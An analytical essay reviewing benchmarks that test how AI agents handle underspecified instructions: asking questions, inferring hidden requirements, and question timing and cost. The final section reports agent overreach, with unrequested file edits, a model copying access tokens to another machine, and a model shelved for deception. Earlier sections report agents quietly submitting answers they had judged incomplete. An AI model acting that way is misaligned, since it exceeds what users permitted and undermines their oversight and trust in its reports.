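A vague detail can do more harm than a missing one. On altered tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash reached a pass@3 of 29.6% when the detail was deleted, 27.5% when a generic phrase replaced it, and 19.2% when vague wording replaced it. These results fit Pu and colleagues' view that agents notice a deleted detail more easily than a vague one. One original task requires spreadsheet headers in an exact sky blue and horizontally centred cells. Deleting both details leaves "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which suggests that a word is missing. In the vague version, the headers must be "a specific shade of blue", and an agent can just pick one.

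This comparison used only one agent, which had no user to ask. Noticing the missing detail could have helped the agent only by making it search or guess more carefully, and the scores do not show whether it did.

Newer models gave the opposite result. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools) on 48 tasks with complete, ambiguous and missing information. The success rate was 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one. For context, the rates were 27.8% and 19.4%. None of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints succeeded, but some of those instructions were misleading as well as incomplete. In a scheduling task, the altered instruction encouraged agents to use any validation material that seemed useful, and the grader failed them for opening it.

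Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that stopped to ask for a missing goal failed. Agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and 13.2% when it was ambiguous. To estimate the effect of answering, Huang and colleagues counted each run in which an agent asked a question as succeeding at that agent's rate with full information. By this estimate, agents do better with a missing goal (36.6% success) than with an ambiguous one (31.6%), whereas without answers they did worse. They still do worse when context or constraints are missing than when they are ambiguous. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers everything.

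*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that ambiguity is easier to notice than missing information, because competing readings appear in the request while missing information leaves no trace. This holds when a prohibition is deleted, since the remaining request looks normal, and agents asked questions in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints. But a request with no goal is visibly incomplete. How visible the gap is seems to matter more than whether someone deleted the detail or made it vague.

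### The same instruction with a different agent

Pu and colleagues describe an outcome-critical task as one that an agent cannot complete without the missing information. Their own results show that this depends on the agent. These are the pass@3 rates on the 31 SWE-Bench Pro variants labelled outcome-critical:

| Model | Full instruction | Detail missing | Detail missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
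| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 26% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 45% | 48% |

Sonnet solved nearly half of the SWE-Bench Pro variants labeled "outcome-critical" without the supposedly essential detail. GPT-5.2 solved none of them but all 69 of the others. The definitions would produce this clean split if the labels came from GPT-5.2's own runs, in which case "outcome-critical" would mean that GPT-5.2 failed three times.

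Three failures are also weak evidence that success is impossible. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail three times in a row with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. Some of the tasks Sonnet solved may therefore have been mislabeled because GPT-5.2 failed by chance, and Sonnet may have solved others by recalling the public fixes. A different agent may also find or infer what GPT-5.2 missed, in which case the instruction is adequate for that agent.

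Older models show the same dependence. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) left requirements out of prompts for tasks such as giving travel advice. The reasoning model o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than the smaller Llama 3.3. Newer versions did not always do better. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write easily skimmed text when the prompt did not ask for it, so an unchanged prompt produced worse results. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because models followed each one less reliably as the list grew.

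The harness matters too. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with missing information, then added firm guidance about asking questions and a new tool for asking them. Pass@3 rose from 7% to 53% for GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. That guidance would count as part of the instruction if a user wrote it, and as part of the agent if the harness's developer wrote it.

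An instruction therefore has no fixed quality score that holds for every agent. What one can measure is the loss for a particular agent *a* given a partial instruction *i*:

loss(*i*, *a*) = success of *a* with the full instruction − success of *a* with *i*

On the 31 variants above, the loss is 72 points for GPT-5.2, 58 for Gemini 3 Pro, 51 for Sonnet and 41 for Gemini 3 Flash. An average over the four would describe only those models and would need measuring again when the models changed. One also can't infer the loss from an agent's score on clear tasks. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the two GPT-5.6 models ranked highest with full instructions and lowest, on average, with incomplete ones.

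This becomes a practical problem when a label also determines how an agent should behave. The code that Pu and colleagues published gives "clarify" as the correct decision for outcome-critical variants and "proceed" for divergent and benign ones. By this standard, an agent that finds an outcome-critical detail in the project files, as a good colleague would, is wrong not to ask. An agent that gets a divergent task right once in three attempts is correct to proceed, though a user who received the wrong payroll the other two times would probably have preferred a question.

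## Holding the agent responsible for not asking

When a task is missing a fact that only the user knows, and the user is there to answer, a good agent should notice the gap and ask. If it doesn't ask and then fails, the failure is the agent's fault. Several benchmarks test this by giving agents incomplete tasks and someone to question. Before blaming the agent, their designers have to show that it could do the task once it had the fact, and that it could not have found or guessed the fact by itself.

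### Noticing, asking and using the answer

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark of this type, now called Ambig-SWE. The paper divides success into three separate skills: detecting that something is missing, asking for it, and using the answer. GPT-4o summarised the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the general problem but dropping important details. In the Full condition, the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the Hidden condition, it received only the summary. It could not ask questions in either condition. In the Interaction condition, it received the summary and could question a simulated user that had the full issue.

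Interaction improved performance by up to 74%, the headline result. This is Claude Haiku 3.5's relative gain over the Hidden condition. Haiku solved 26.8% of the tasks when it could ask, which implies a Hidden score of about 15% and a gain of about 11 percentage points. By asking, it reached roughly 80% of the score it got with the full issue, while two open models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54% of theirs.

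The prompt behind the 74% figure told agents that the user was holding details back and required them to ask, so the figure does not measure whether agents notice gaps. To test this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a random mix of full and summarised issues, with prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. When the prompt did not mention questions, the models almost never asked any. With the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 82% of the summarised issues and only 3% of the full ones. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly all of both, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

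An agent's questions also have to get useful answers. Llama tended to ask vague ones, such as whether any workarounds existed. Deepseek-v2 often asked about details of the code that the person reporting the bug did not know. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder averaged six, with similar success rates.

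Ambig-SWE is weak evidence for blaming an agent for not asking, though. A detail missing from the summary may still be in the code, or in the model's memory of a public project, so the agent may not have needed to ask. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the prompt in the Full condition did not reveal, so asking could give the agent more than the omitted details. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the tasks on which it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others.

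### Tasks that agents should not pass by guessing

Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI designed HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, to rule out these alternatives. Half of its 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro and half from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers questions by writing SQL database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task, for a total of 1,131.

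In 42% of the blockers, a necessary value is missing. One request concerns "overcrowded" schools, but nothing defines overcrowding. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a reference to a platform's early days, which could mean almost any period. The remaining 22% are contradictory. In one software task, part of the specification favours keeping the attribution in referral links and another part favours removing it, with no rule about which takes priority.

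Agents usually run into blockers partway through the work. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before starting will therefore miss most of the blockers.

Each blocker had to have one exact answer, and annotators could not use common defaults such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer might guess them.

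A task then enters the benchmark only if it passes two automatic checks. The necessity check limits the pass rate without asking to 5%. The sufficiency check requires at least one model to pass close to 90% of the time when given every answer.

The sufficiency check shows that a current model can do the task, and the necessity check shows that models rarely succeed without the missing information. When an agent that could have asked still fails, the most likely explanation is that it asked badly or not at all.

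A model may still fail a task because it lacks the ability, since a task is admitted if just one capable model can solve it. GPT-5.4 passed only 67.3% of the software tasks even with every answer supplied, so the fair comparison is between each model's score and its own score with full information. Having full information from the start makes the tasks a little easier than the real test, because an agent that gets an answer halfway through may have to undo work.

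### Scoring the questions

A pass rate alone would reward an agent for asking about everything. Trinh and colleagues therefore also score the questions, using two quantities:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either quantity is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

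Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average of the two would give 44%. If the agent had asked only the four useful questions, it would have scored 88.9%.

The formula treats the two faults as equally bad. An agent with 80% precision and 8% recall also scores 14.5%, but it has barely bothered the user and has probably delivered wrong work. Recall is more informative for deciding whether an agent should have spoken up.

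A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulates the user who answers the agent's questions. It compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the exact answer or the words "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, it recognised 91% of the relevant questions. At that rate, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers, and never rephrased, would get all four answers only about 69% of the time, so the simulated user's errors cause some of the failures.

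### What happened when agents had to decide

The pass rates below are pass@3, and the last three columns describe the runs in which agents could ask:

| Tasks | Model | Full information | Can ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
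| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model lost between 51 and 81 points. The GPT models asked too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per SQL task, although those tasks have about four blockers each. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions on the same tasks, but most of them did not address a blocker.

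The pass rates understate how well the agents asked, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the SQL blockers. If it resolved each blocker independently at that rate, it would resolve all four in a task in 0.612⁴, or about 14%, of runs, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to the 39.3% it scored.

Ask-F1 does not reliably predict success either. On software tasks, GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 but passed far fewer tasks. It wasted fewer questions but left more blockers unresolved.

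Trinh and colleagues had an LLM judge sort the failures by cause. In one run, the user asked for mentorship badges, and GPT-5.4 silently dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it could not complete the task, then submitted an answer anyway. In SQL runs where Claude could ask questions, the judge attributed 20 failures to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, and eight of those were of this type. These cases are few, but they are the clearest ones for blaming the agent, because it had noticed the problem and could have asked for help.

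Newer models do much better. The best combined score among the four models above was 24%, but in early December 2026 the top scores on the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain were 79.7% for Muse Wonder and 77.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise may come from changes in the test setup, since Claude Opus 4.6 has gone from 24% to 38.3%. Progress has also been uneven, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3% and the older GPT-5.5 at 39.7%. Still, the top scores show that an agent can meet the standard, which makes it more reasonable to hold other agents to it.

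The harness can also keep an agent from asking. When Trinh and colleagues tested commercial coding agents with their default settings, they found that some harnesses discouraged or blocked questions once coding had begun. Codex improved most when they added blunt warnings such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask". Claude Code responded better when they removed its permission to skip a question if the code might contain the answer. Removing that permission suits HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer, but elsewhere it would produce many needless questions. Whether the model or the harness prevented the question makes little difference to the user, but a developer trying to fix the agent needs to know.

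Some researchers get better results by making the detection of gaps in the instructions a separate job. In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) separated it from the coding. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, their system solved 69.4% of an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, significantly more than a single agent did. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) first searches widely for possible questions, then discards those that would not change the program. With a limit of five questions, it had a higher F1 score than methods that leave the decision to the model, on all four coding agents tested.

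### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The model was Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Ask-F1 makes a poor reward by itself because the model would receive a single number at the end of a long run, with little indication of which question had helped. They replaced it with a shaped reward, which gives feedback along the way:

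reward = 0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × useless questions + blockers found ÷ all blockers

A question counts as useless if it is irrelevant or repeats one the user has already answered. If a task has four blockers and the model asks three useful questions and two useless ones, it scores 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45, while a model that asks nothing scores zero.

The reward also implicitly sets a threshold for interrupting the user. With four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, and a wasted question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. Many users would want better odds than that before an agent interrupted them.

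Trinh and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 others of each type. Precision and recall improved in both domains. Pass@3 improved too, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the finished work passes. Each version also asked better questions in the domain it wasn't trained on, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve.

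The model could also have improved by learning to expect several gaps in any task, since every task in training and testing had at least three blockers. Its better precision is some evidence against this, because a habit of asking would not make its questions more accurate. But a model with that habit might ask users needless questions when their instructions are complete. Testing the trained model on a mix of complete and incomplete tasks, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether it does this.

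### Gaps an agent can reasonably fill, and users who don't know

HiL-Bench deliberately leaves out gaps that a sensible agent would fill without asking. Such gaps seem to be common in ordinary work. Liu and colleagues judged that agents could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later. Being able to ask added only six points to average pass@3 on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Pu and colleagues altered without screening out guessable details. The losses of 51 to 81 points on HiL-Bench therefore measure the damage when asking is the only way to succeed, not how often failing to ask causes a real task to fail.

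Trinh and colleagues reply that a benchmark that allows guessing cannot separate good judgement from luck. They also put every task through five or six rounds of human review for realism, and argue that some knowledge will never be written down. This is a good defence of blaming the agent within the benchmark, but it does not make the benchmark representative. An agent tuned to the benchmark might ask a user to name a port that any developer would have guessed.

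The simulated user is also unusually helpful. It has one exact answer for every blocker, gives it immediately and never changes it. Trinh and colleagues chose fixed answers so that every agent gets the same reply to an equivalent question, which makes the scores reproducible. In Ambig-SWE the simulated user could say that it didn't have the information, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that it may still be more cooperative than real people. A real user might be away, or might not have decided yet. If asking would have brought no answer, not asking did not cause the failure, though the agent may still be at fault for hiding its assumption.

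### What a question costs

Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions, but a relevant one is free. Real users pay for both. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, try to put a figure on this. An LLM judge rates how easy each question is to read, from 0 to 20, and how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. The cost of the question is then:

cost = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

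Suppose a shop's agent asks a customer to confirm their only order, and the judge gives the question 18 for readability and 1 for value. The question counts as 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2 units. Asking whether the customer would accept a particular replacement gets the same readability score but 9 for value, because only the customer can answer, so that question counts as 1.2 units.

Zhang and colleagues weigh this against the result:

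utility = task reward − *λ* × cost

Here *λ* is the amount of reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. Their example value of 0.03 makes each unit worth three points on a 100-point scale. The question about the only order would then have to raise the expected reward by six points to be worth asking, and the question about the replacement by 3.6 points.

An agent that skips a question has made a mistake only if the expected benefit of asking outweighed the burden on that user, and the agent has to judge this before it knows how the task will turn out. In HiL-Bench, asking is almost always worthwhile because any unresolved blocker makes the task fail. In a shopping task, a wrong guess about the colour may matter much more to some customers than to others.

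Zhang and colleagues limited eight models to between one and three questions in customer-service tasks. The limits reduced the attention that questions demanded by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Some of that reward would have been earned without asking anything, so the limits removed more than 6% to 14% of the benefit of asking. A limit of three would make many HiL-Bench tasks impossible, because they have four or five blockers and each question can resolve only one.

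Models that asked more often did not reliably gain more. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of user effort as any of the other six models. The users in these experiments were simulated too, but human annotators checked the effort measure by comparing pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When the annotators saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the measure 75% of the time.

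### When the question comes too late

An agent may ask the right question after it has already done most of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the cost of delay using 84 of the altered tasks from LHAW. They did not wait for agents to ask. Instead they supplied the missing detail at a fixed point, counted as a percentage of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. These are some of the pass@3 rates:

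| Tasks and missing detail | Full instruction | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal restored nearly all of the lost performance when it happened early and none when it happened late. Gulati and colleagues explain that every later action depends on the goal, while a missing data source affects only some of them. MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark is the first or second action.

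They state in their summary that supplying any type of detail after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. Their SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since a goal supplied at 90% raised the pass rate from 46% to 71%. Some of those tasks needed only one action, so all five points for supplying details fell at the same moment, which reduced the differences between them. Each row also covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

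Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide when to ask, in 300 sessions on office tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with the first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asks at the best time. But the evidence that a missing goal must be supplied early comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On the office tasks, pass rates were 8% to 12% no matter when they supplied the goal, and 12% if they never did, so the late questions in those sessions may have done no harm.

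A question asked halfway through a run may not be late. Many HiL-Bench blockers become visible only after the agent opens the database or reads the code, so it could hardly have asked about them earlier. Whether the agent waited too long depends on when the blocker first became visible, which the percentage of the run completed does not show.

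## Holding the agent responsible for what it could have found out

In HiL-Bench, the user knows the missing fact, so the agent only has to ask. The user who wanted a retry module for a shop's checkout could not have warned the agent about double charges, but the agent could have found the risk in the request logs.

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of tasks like this one, and released it in October 2026. They argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs, not as the objective itself. The agent can work out the missing requirements from the project's code or records, or by running experiments, so it cannot blame the user for withholding a requirement it missed.

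### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Liu and colleagues add inferred requirements to the stated and true requirements. The inferred requirements are the agent's working list, which starts from the instruction and changes as the agent learns more.

In the payment example, an agent that opens the logs and finds a charge for an order that timed out can add "one charge per order" to its list before writing any code.

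Success is the product of the yes-or-no checks, so every requirement must hold. Suppose *r*₁ is 1 if the checkout retries after a timeout, and *r*₂ is 1 if each order gets exactly one charge. A retry module built exactly as the user asked then gets

*U* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ = 1 × 0 = 0

Liu and colleagues also report a more forgiving score, the share of requirements met, which would be 50% here.

An agent can learn how the true requirements differ from the stated ones through user feedback or its own investigation. With feedback, the agent delivers the module, the shop charges some customers twice, and the user notices and asks for a correction. Investigation can reveal the problem before any customer is charged twice. The final code can be the same either way, so the benchmark grades every submission to show how much the agent had worked out before the user complained.

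### Making sure there is something to find

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The user's first message covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

A pipeline of four AI agents, running on Claude Opus 5, drafted the tasks from fully specified ones. A planner wrote the five requirements, invented a user who understood only some of them, and chose a file, record or experiment that would reveal each requirement the user didn't understand. A builder then made the project, two versions of the instruction and a complete solution. The solution had to pass all five checks, and the starting code had to fail all five.

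An auditor looked for files that revealed a requirement and named the exact evidence for each one. It also wrote a solution using only the full instruction and the project, to confirm that the instruction was sufficient. That check matters because the software tasks were derived from DeepSWE, where the *TestJack* audit had found unclear descriptions. Finally, a calibrator ran agents on each task and decided whether failures came from the agent or from a defect in the task.

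Human experts then reviewed every task, ran agents on it and fixed what was wrong. They checked that the evidence for each requirement pointed to only one correct behaviour.

This is careful work, but the reviewers knew what they were looking for, and evidence can seem clear to someone who already has the answer. Liu and colleagues report no score for human engineers who started with only the user's message. The best model met all five requirements at its first attempt on 18 of the 64 tasks, so at least those 18 are fair. For any task that no agent solved this way, only the reviewers' judgement supports the claim that a capable agent could have done so.

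### Three conditions

In the Full condition, the instruction states all five requirements. In the Partial condition, it contains only what the user understands. In both conditions, the agent's system prompt warns that the owner may be "partial or wrong about causes" and tells the agent to inspect the project and run experiments.

In the Literal condition, the agent gets the partial instruction with a different system prompt, under which it must treat the user's requests as the complete specification. It must not infer further requirements from documents or failed experiments, and must leave other defects alone even if fixing them would improve the project.

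Comparing Partial with Full shows how much worse an agent does when it has to find the requirements itself. Comparing Literal with Partial shows how much looking for them helps, since the user's first message is the same in both.

One system prompt forbids inference and the other urges it, whereas developers typically do neither. The difference between Literal and Partial is therefore probably larger than the gain from adding advice to infer to an agent's ordinary prompt. The prompt also states how many submissions the agent may make, four in the Partial condition and one in the Full condition. An agent with four chances may submit its first attempt sooner, which would make the loss from missing information look larger than it is.

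### What agents lost and what feedback recovered

These are the shares of tasks on which eight leading models met all five requirements:

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, fourth submission | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
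| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

The models' pass rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points between Full and the first Partial submission. The drop is this large partly because one missed requirement fails the whole task. The average share of requirements met fell by a smaller but still large 23 to 43 points.

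A better instruction would have prevented most of these failures, since the same agents usually succeed when given one. But the user could not have written it, because they did not know the missing requirements. A better agent could also have prevented the failures by using the information in the project. It is therefore more reasonable to blame the agent, if the evidence was as clear as the reviewers thought.

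Treating the instruction as evidence, rather than executing it literally, raised the share of requirements each model met at the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points. The rate of complete success rose much less, by between 1.5 points (one extra task) for GLM-5.3-Flash and 18.8 points for Kimi K3. Agents that looked for missing requirements usually found some of them, but seldom all.

Even with full instructions, the eight models solved an average of only 49% of the research tasks, compared with 89% of the software tasks, so many of the research failures had nothing to do with missing information. The models also lost a larger share of their score on research tasks when they had to find the requirements themselves. Liu and colleagues explain that a missing software requirement often causes a visible failure when the agent runs the program, whereas the agent has to read the records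 to find a missing research requirement, such as a rule about which controls to include.

After each failed submission, the simulated user describes one problem they noticed and asks the agent to fix it. By the fourth submission, success rates rose to between 23% and 63%, still 16 to 47 points below the Full result.

The protocol makes it hard for an agent to pass by relying on feedback alone. The agent gets four submissions, so the user can complain only three times, each time about one requirement. An agent that meets one of five requirements in its first submission, and then fixes only what the user reports, finishes with four and fails. To pass, it would have to infer at least one requirement or satisfy one by luck while fixing another.

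Agents often failed to fix even what the user reported. After the first submission, they fixed 37% to 59% of the reported requirements by their next attempt, depending on the model. They met at most 18% of the remaining unstated requirements before the user mentioned them. Across the eight models, 40% of reported requirements were still unmet two submissions later, but the same models met 84% of those when the full instruction stated them. So the models could write the necessary code but did not work out the general rule from the user's complaint.

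One software task shows why that step is difficult. The user reports that a program finished reading a response without releasing its network connection. The program actually needs to release the connection exactly once, whether it finishes normally, fails or stops halfway. An agent that repairs only the reported case leaves the other two broken, and may test only the case it repaired.

Another task asks for a nightly check of a company's server settings. The user explains that the old script raised false alarms when servers listed their settings in a different order, but doesn't mention that a continuing problem should keep one record rather than get a new one each night. GPT-5.6 Luna's first submission met only the stated requirement. After the user complained about duplicate records, Luna fixed them and also met another requirement that nobody had mentioned. It met all five requirements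 after two more complaints. Kimi K3 also met all five after three complaints, but it had found two of the unstated requirements before the first complaint. A grade based only on the final result would give both agents the same credit.

GPT-5.6 Sol got the same message, met two requirements at its first submission, and never improved. It resubmitted unchanged work twice. Its later failures are weak evidence of the original instruction's quality, because by then the user had described the problem and Sol had not fixed it.

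### How agents mishandled the evidence

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed episodes from the Partial condition and gave each a single main cause. In 72 of them, the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements:

| What the agent did | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Made up its own rule in place of the project's rule, and kept to it | 25 |
| Ran a test that showed the violation, but never fixed it | 21 |
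| Repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| Never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |

Of the other 28 episodes, four failed because a repair broke something that had worked. The remaining 24 ended in what Liu and colleagues call behavioural collapse, such as the agent repeating the same action until the run stopped.

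The agent bears the most blame in the 21 cases where its own test had displayed the problem, because the information was clearly not hard to find. Blame is shared more evenly in the ten cases where the user was mistaken, since the instruction misled the agent. In the five cases where the agent didn't run a decisive experiment, the verdict depends on whether a good engineer would have thought to run it, which the reviewers had to judge in hindsight.

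Small open models accounted for 18 of the 100 episodes, and 14 of those ended in collapse. Liu and colleagues tested four such models, and three of them solved at most one of the 64 tasks even with full instructions. Their scores of zero in the Partial condition therefore don't measure the effect of missing information, because they would have failed anyway. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, met slightly more requirements with the partial instruction than with the full one (5.9% against 0.6%), which makes no sense as an effect of the instruction. The fourth, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved ten tasks with full instructions and none with partial ones, so missing information did hurt its performance.

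A developer might hope to fix the problem by making the agent investigate before it acts. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran three models in a plan mode, which withheld the editing tools until the agent had written a plan:

| Model | Requirements met, Partial | Requirements met, plan mode | Complete success, Partial | Complete success, plan mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.6% | 45.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
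| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 21.9% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 21.9% |

None of them achieved complete success more often. Luna met slightly more requirements, but that may be chance, since its Partial score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three repeats. The agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote an incomplete plan and then carried it out. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model itself needs to improve. The evidence for that is weak because it comes from only three models and one simple design, and a different harness might require the agent to investigate more before accepting its plan.

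The plan-mode agents, like those in the Full condition, could submit only once. If having four submissions had made agents careless with their first attempt, scores should have risen when they had only one. Scores mostly fell, although the planning stage could have hidden some improvement.

### When going beyond the instruction is the fault

An agent that looks past its instructions can also do things the user does not want, such as rewriting code the user meant to keep or taking a step that only the user has the authority to approve. The Literal prompt would be a bad way to build a payment system, but some users want an agent to follow instructions that literally when it works with their files.

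In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify about 42,800 recorded runs of coding agents doing everyday work at Meta. They found edits that the user did not ask for, including edits to unrelated files, in 6.6% of runs. They found failures to follow instructions in 16.0%, but this category also covers excessive editing, so the 6.6% may leave out some overreach.

These figures are approximate. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of a classifier's positive verdicts to be correct, so up to one in five could be false alarms, and the classifiers may have missed other cases. A strict classifier could also flag behaviour that TiGanEval rewards, such as adding a check against double charges, because the user did not ask for that change. Still, the flagged changes were probably mostly unwelcome, because the categories came from runs that users had disliked and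 the examples given to the classifiers came from real complaints.

Following instructions and avoiding unrequested changes can improve together. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2% of runs and made unrequested changes in 5.2%, compared with 18.7% and 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some newer models still act when nobody has asked them to. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who only asked questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why the code silently used a fallback instead of reporting a failure. Kimi K3 agreed that this was a flaw and edited three files.

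An LLM judge produced these counts, and a human who checked ten of its verdicts disagreed with three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, and the human did not consider those changes important. The rate of edits that affect a program is therefore lower than the judge's counts imply. In the fallback case, Kimi K3 may well have been right that the user wanted a repair, but the user had not given it permission to make one.

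Being willing to exceed an instruction does not make an agent good at working out what the user needs. Kimi K3 was also much better than Terra at finding unstated requirements in TiGanEval, but two models are too few to establish that the same boldness produces both results, and GPT-5.6 Sol does not fit the pattern. According to Lim and Neo, OpenAI reported that Sol had sometimes exceeded its authority, for instance by copying access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job. Yet Sol met all the requirements on its first attempt in only 10.9% of TiGanEval tasks.

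Overreach has also contributed to a decision not to release a model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and the model was expected in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. Ray also reports that the model was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

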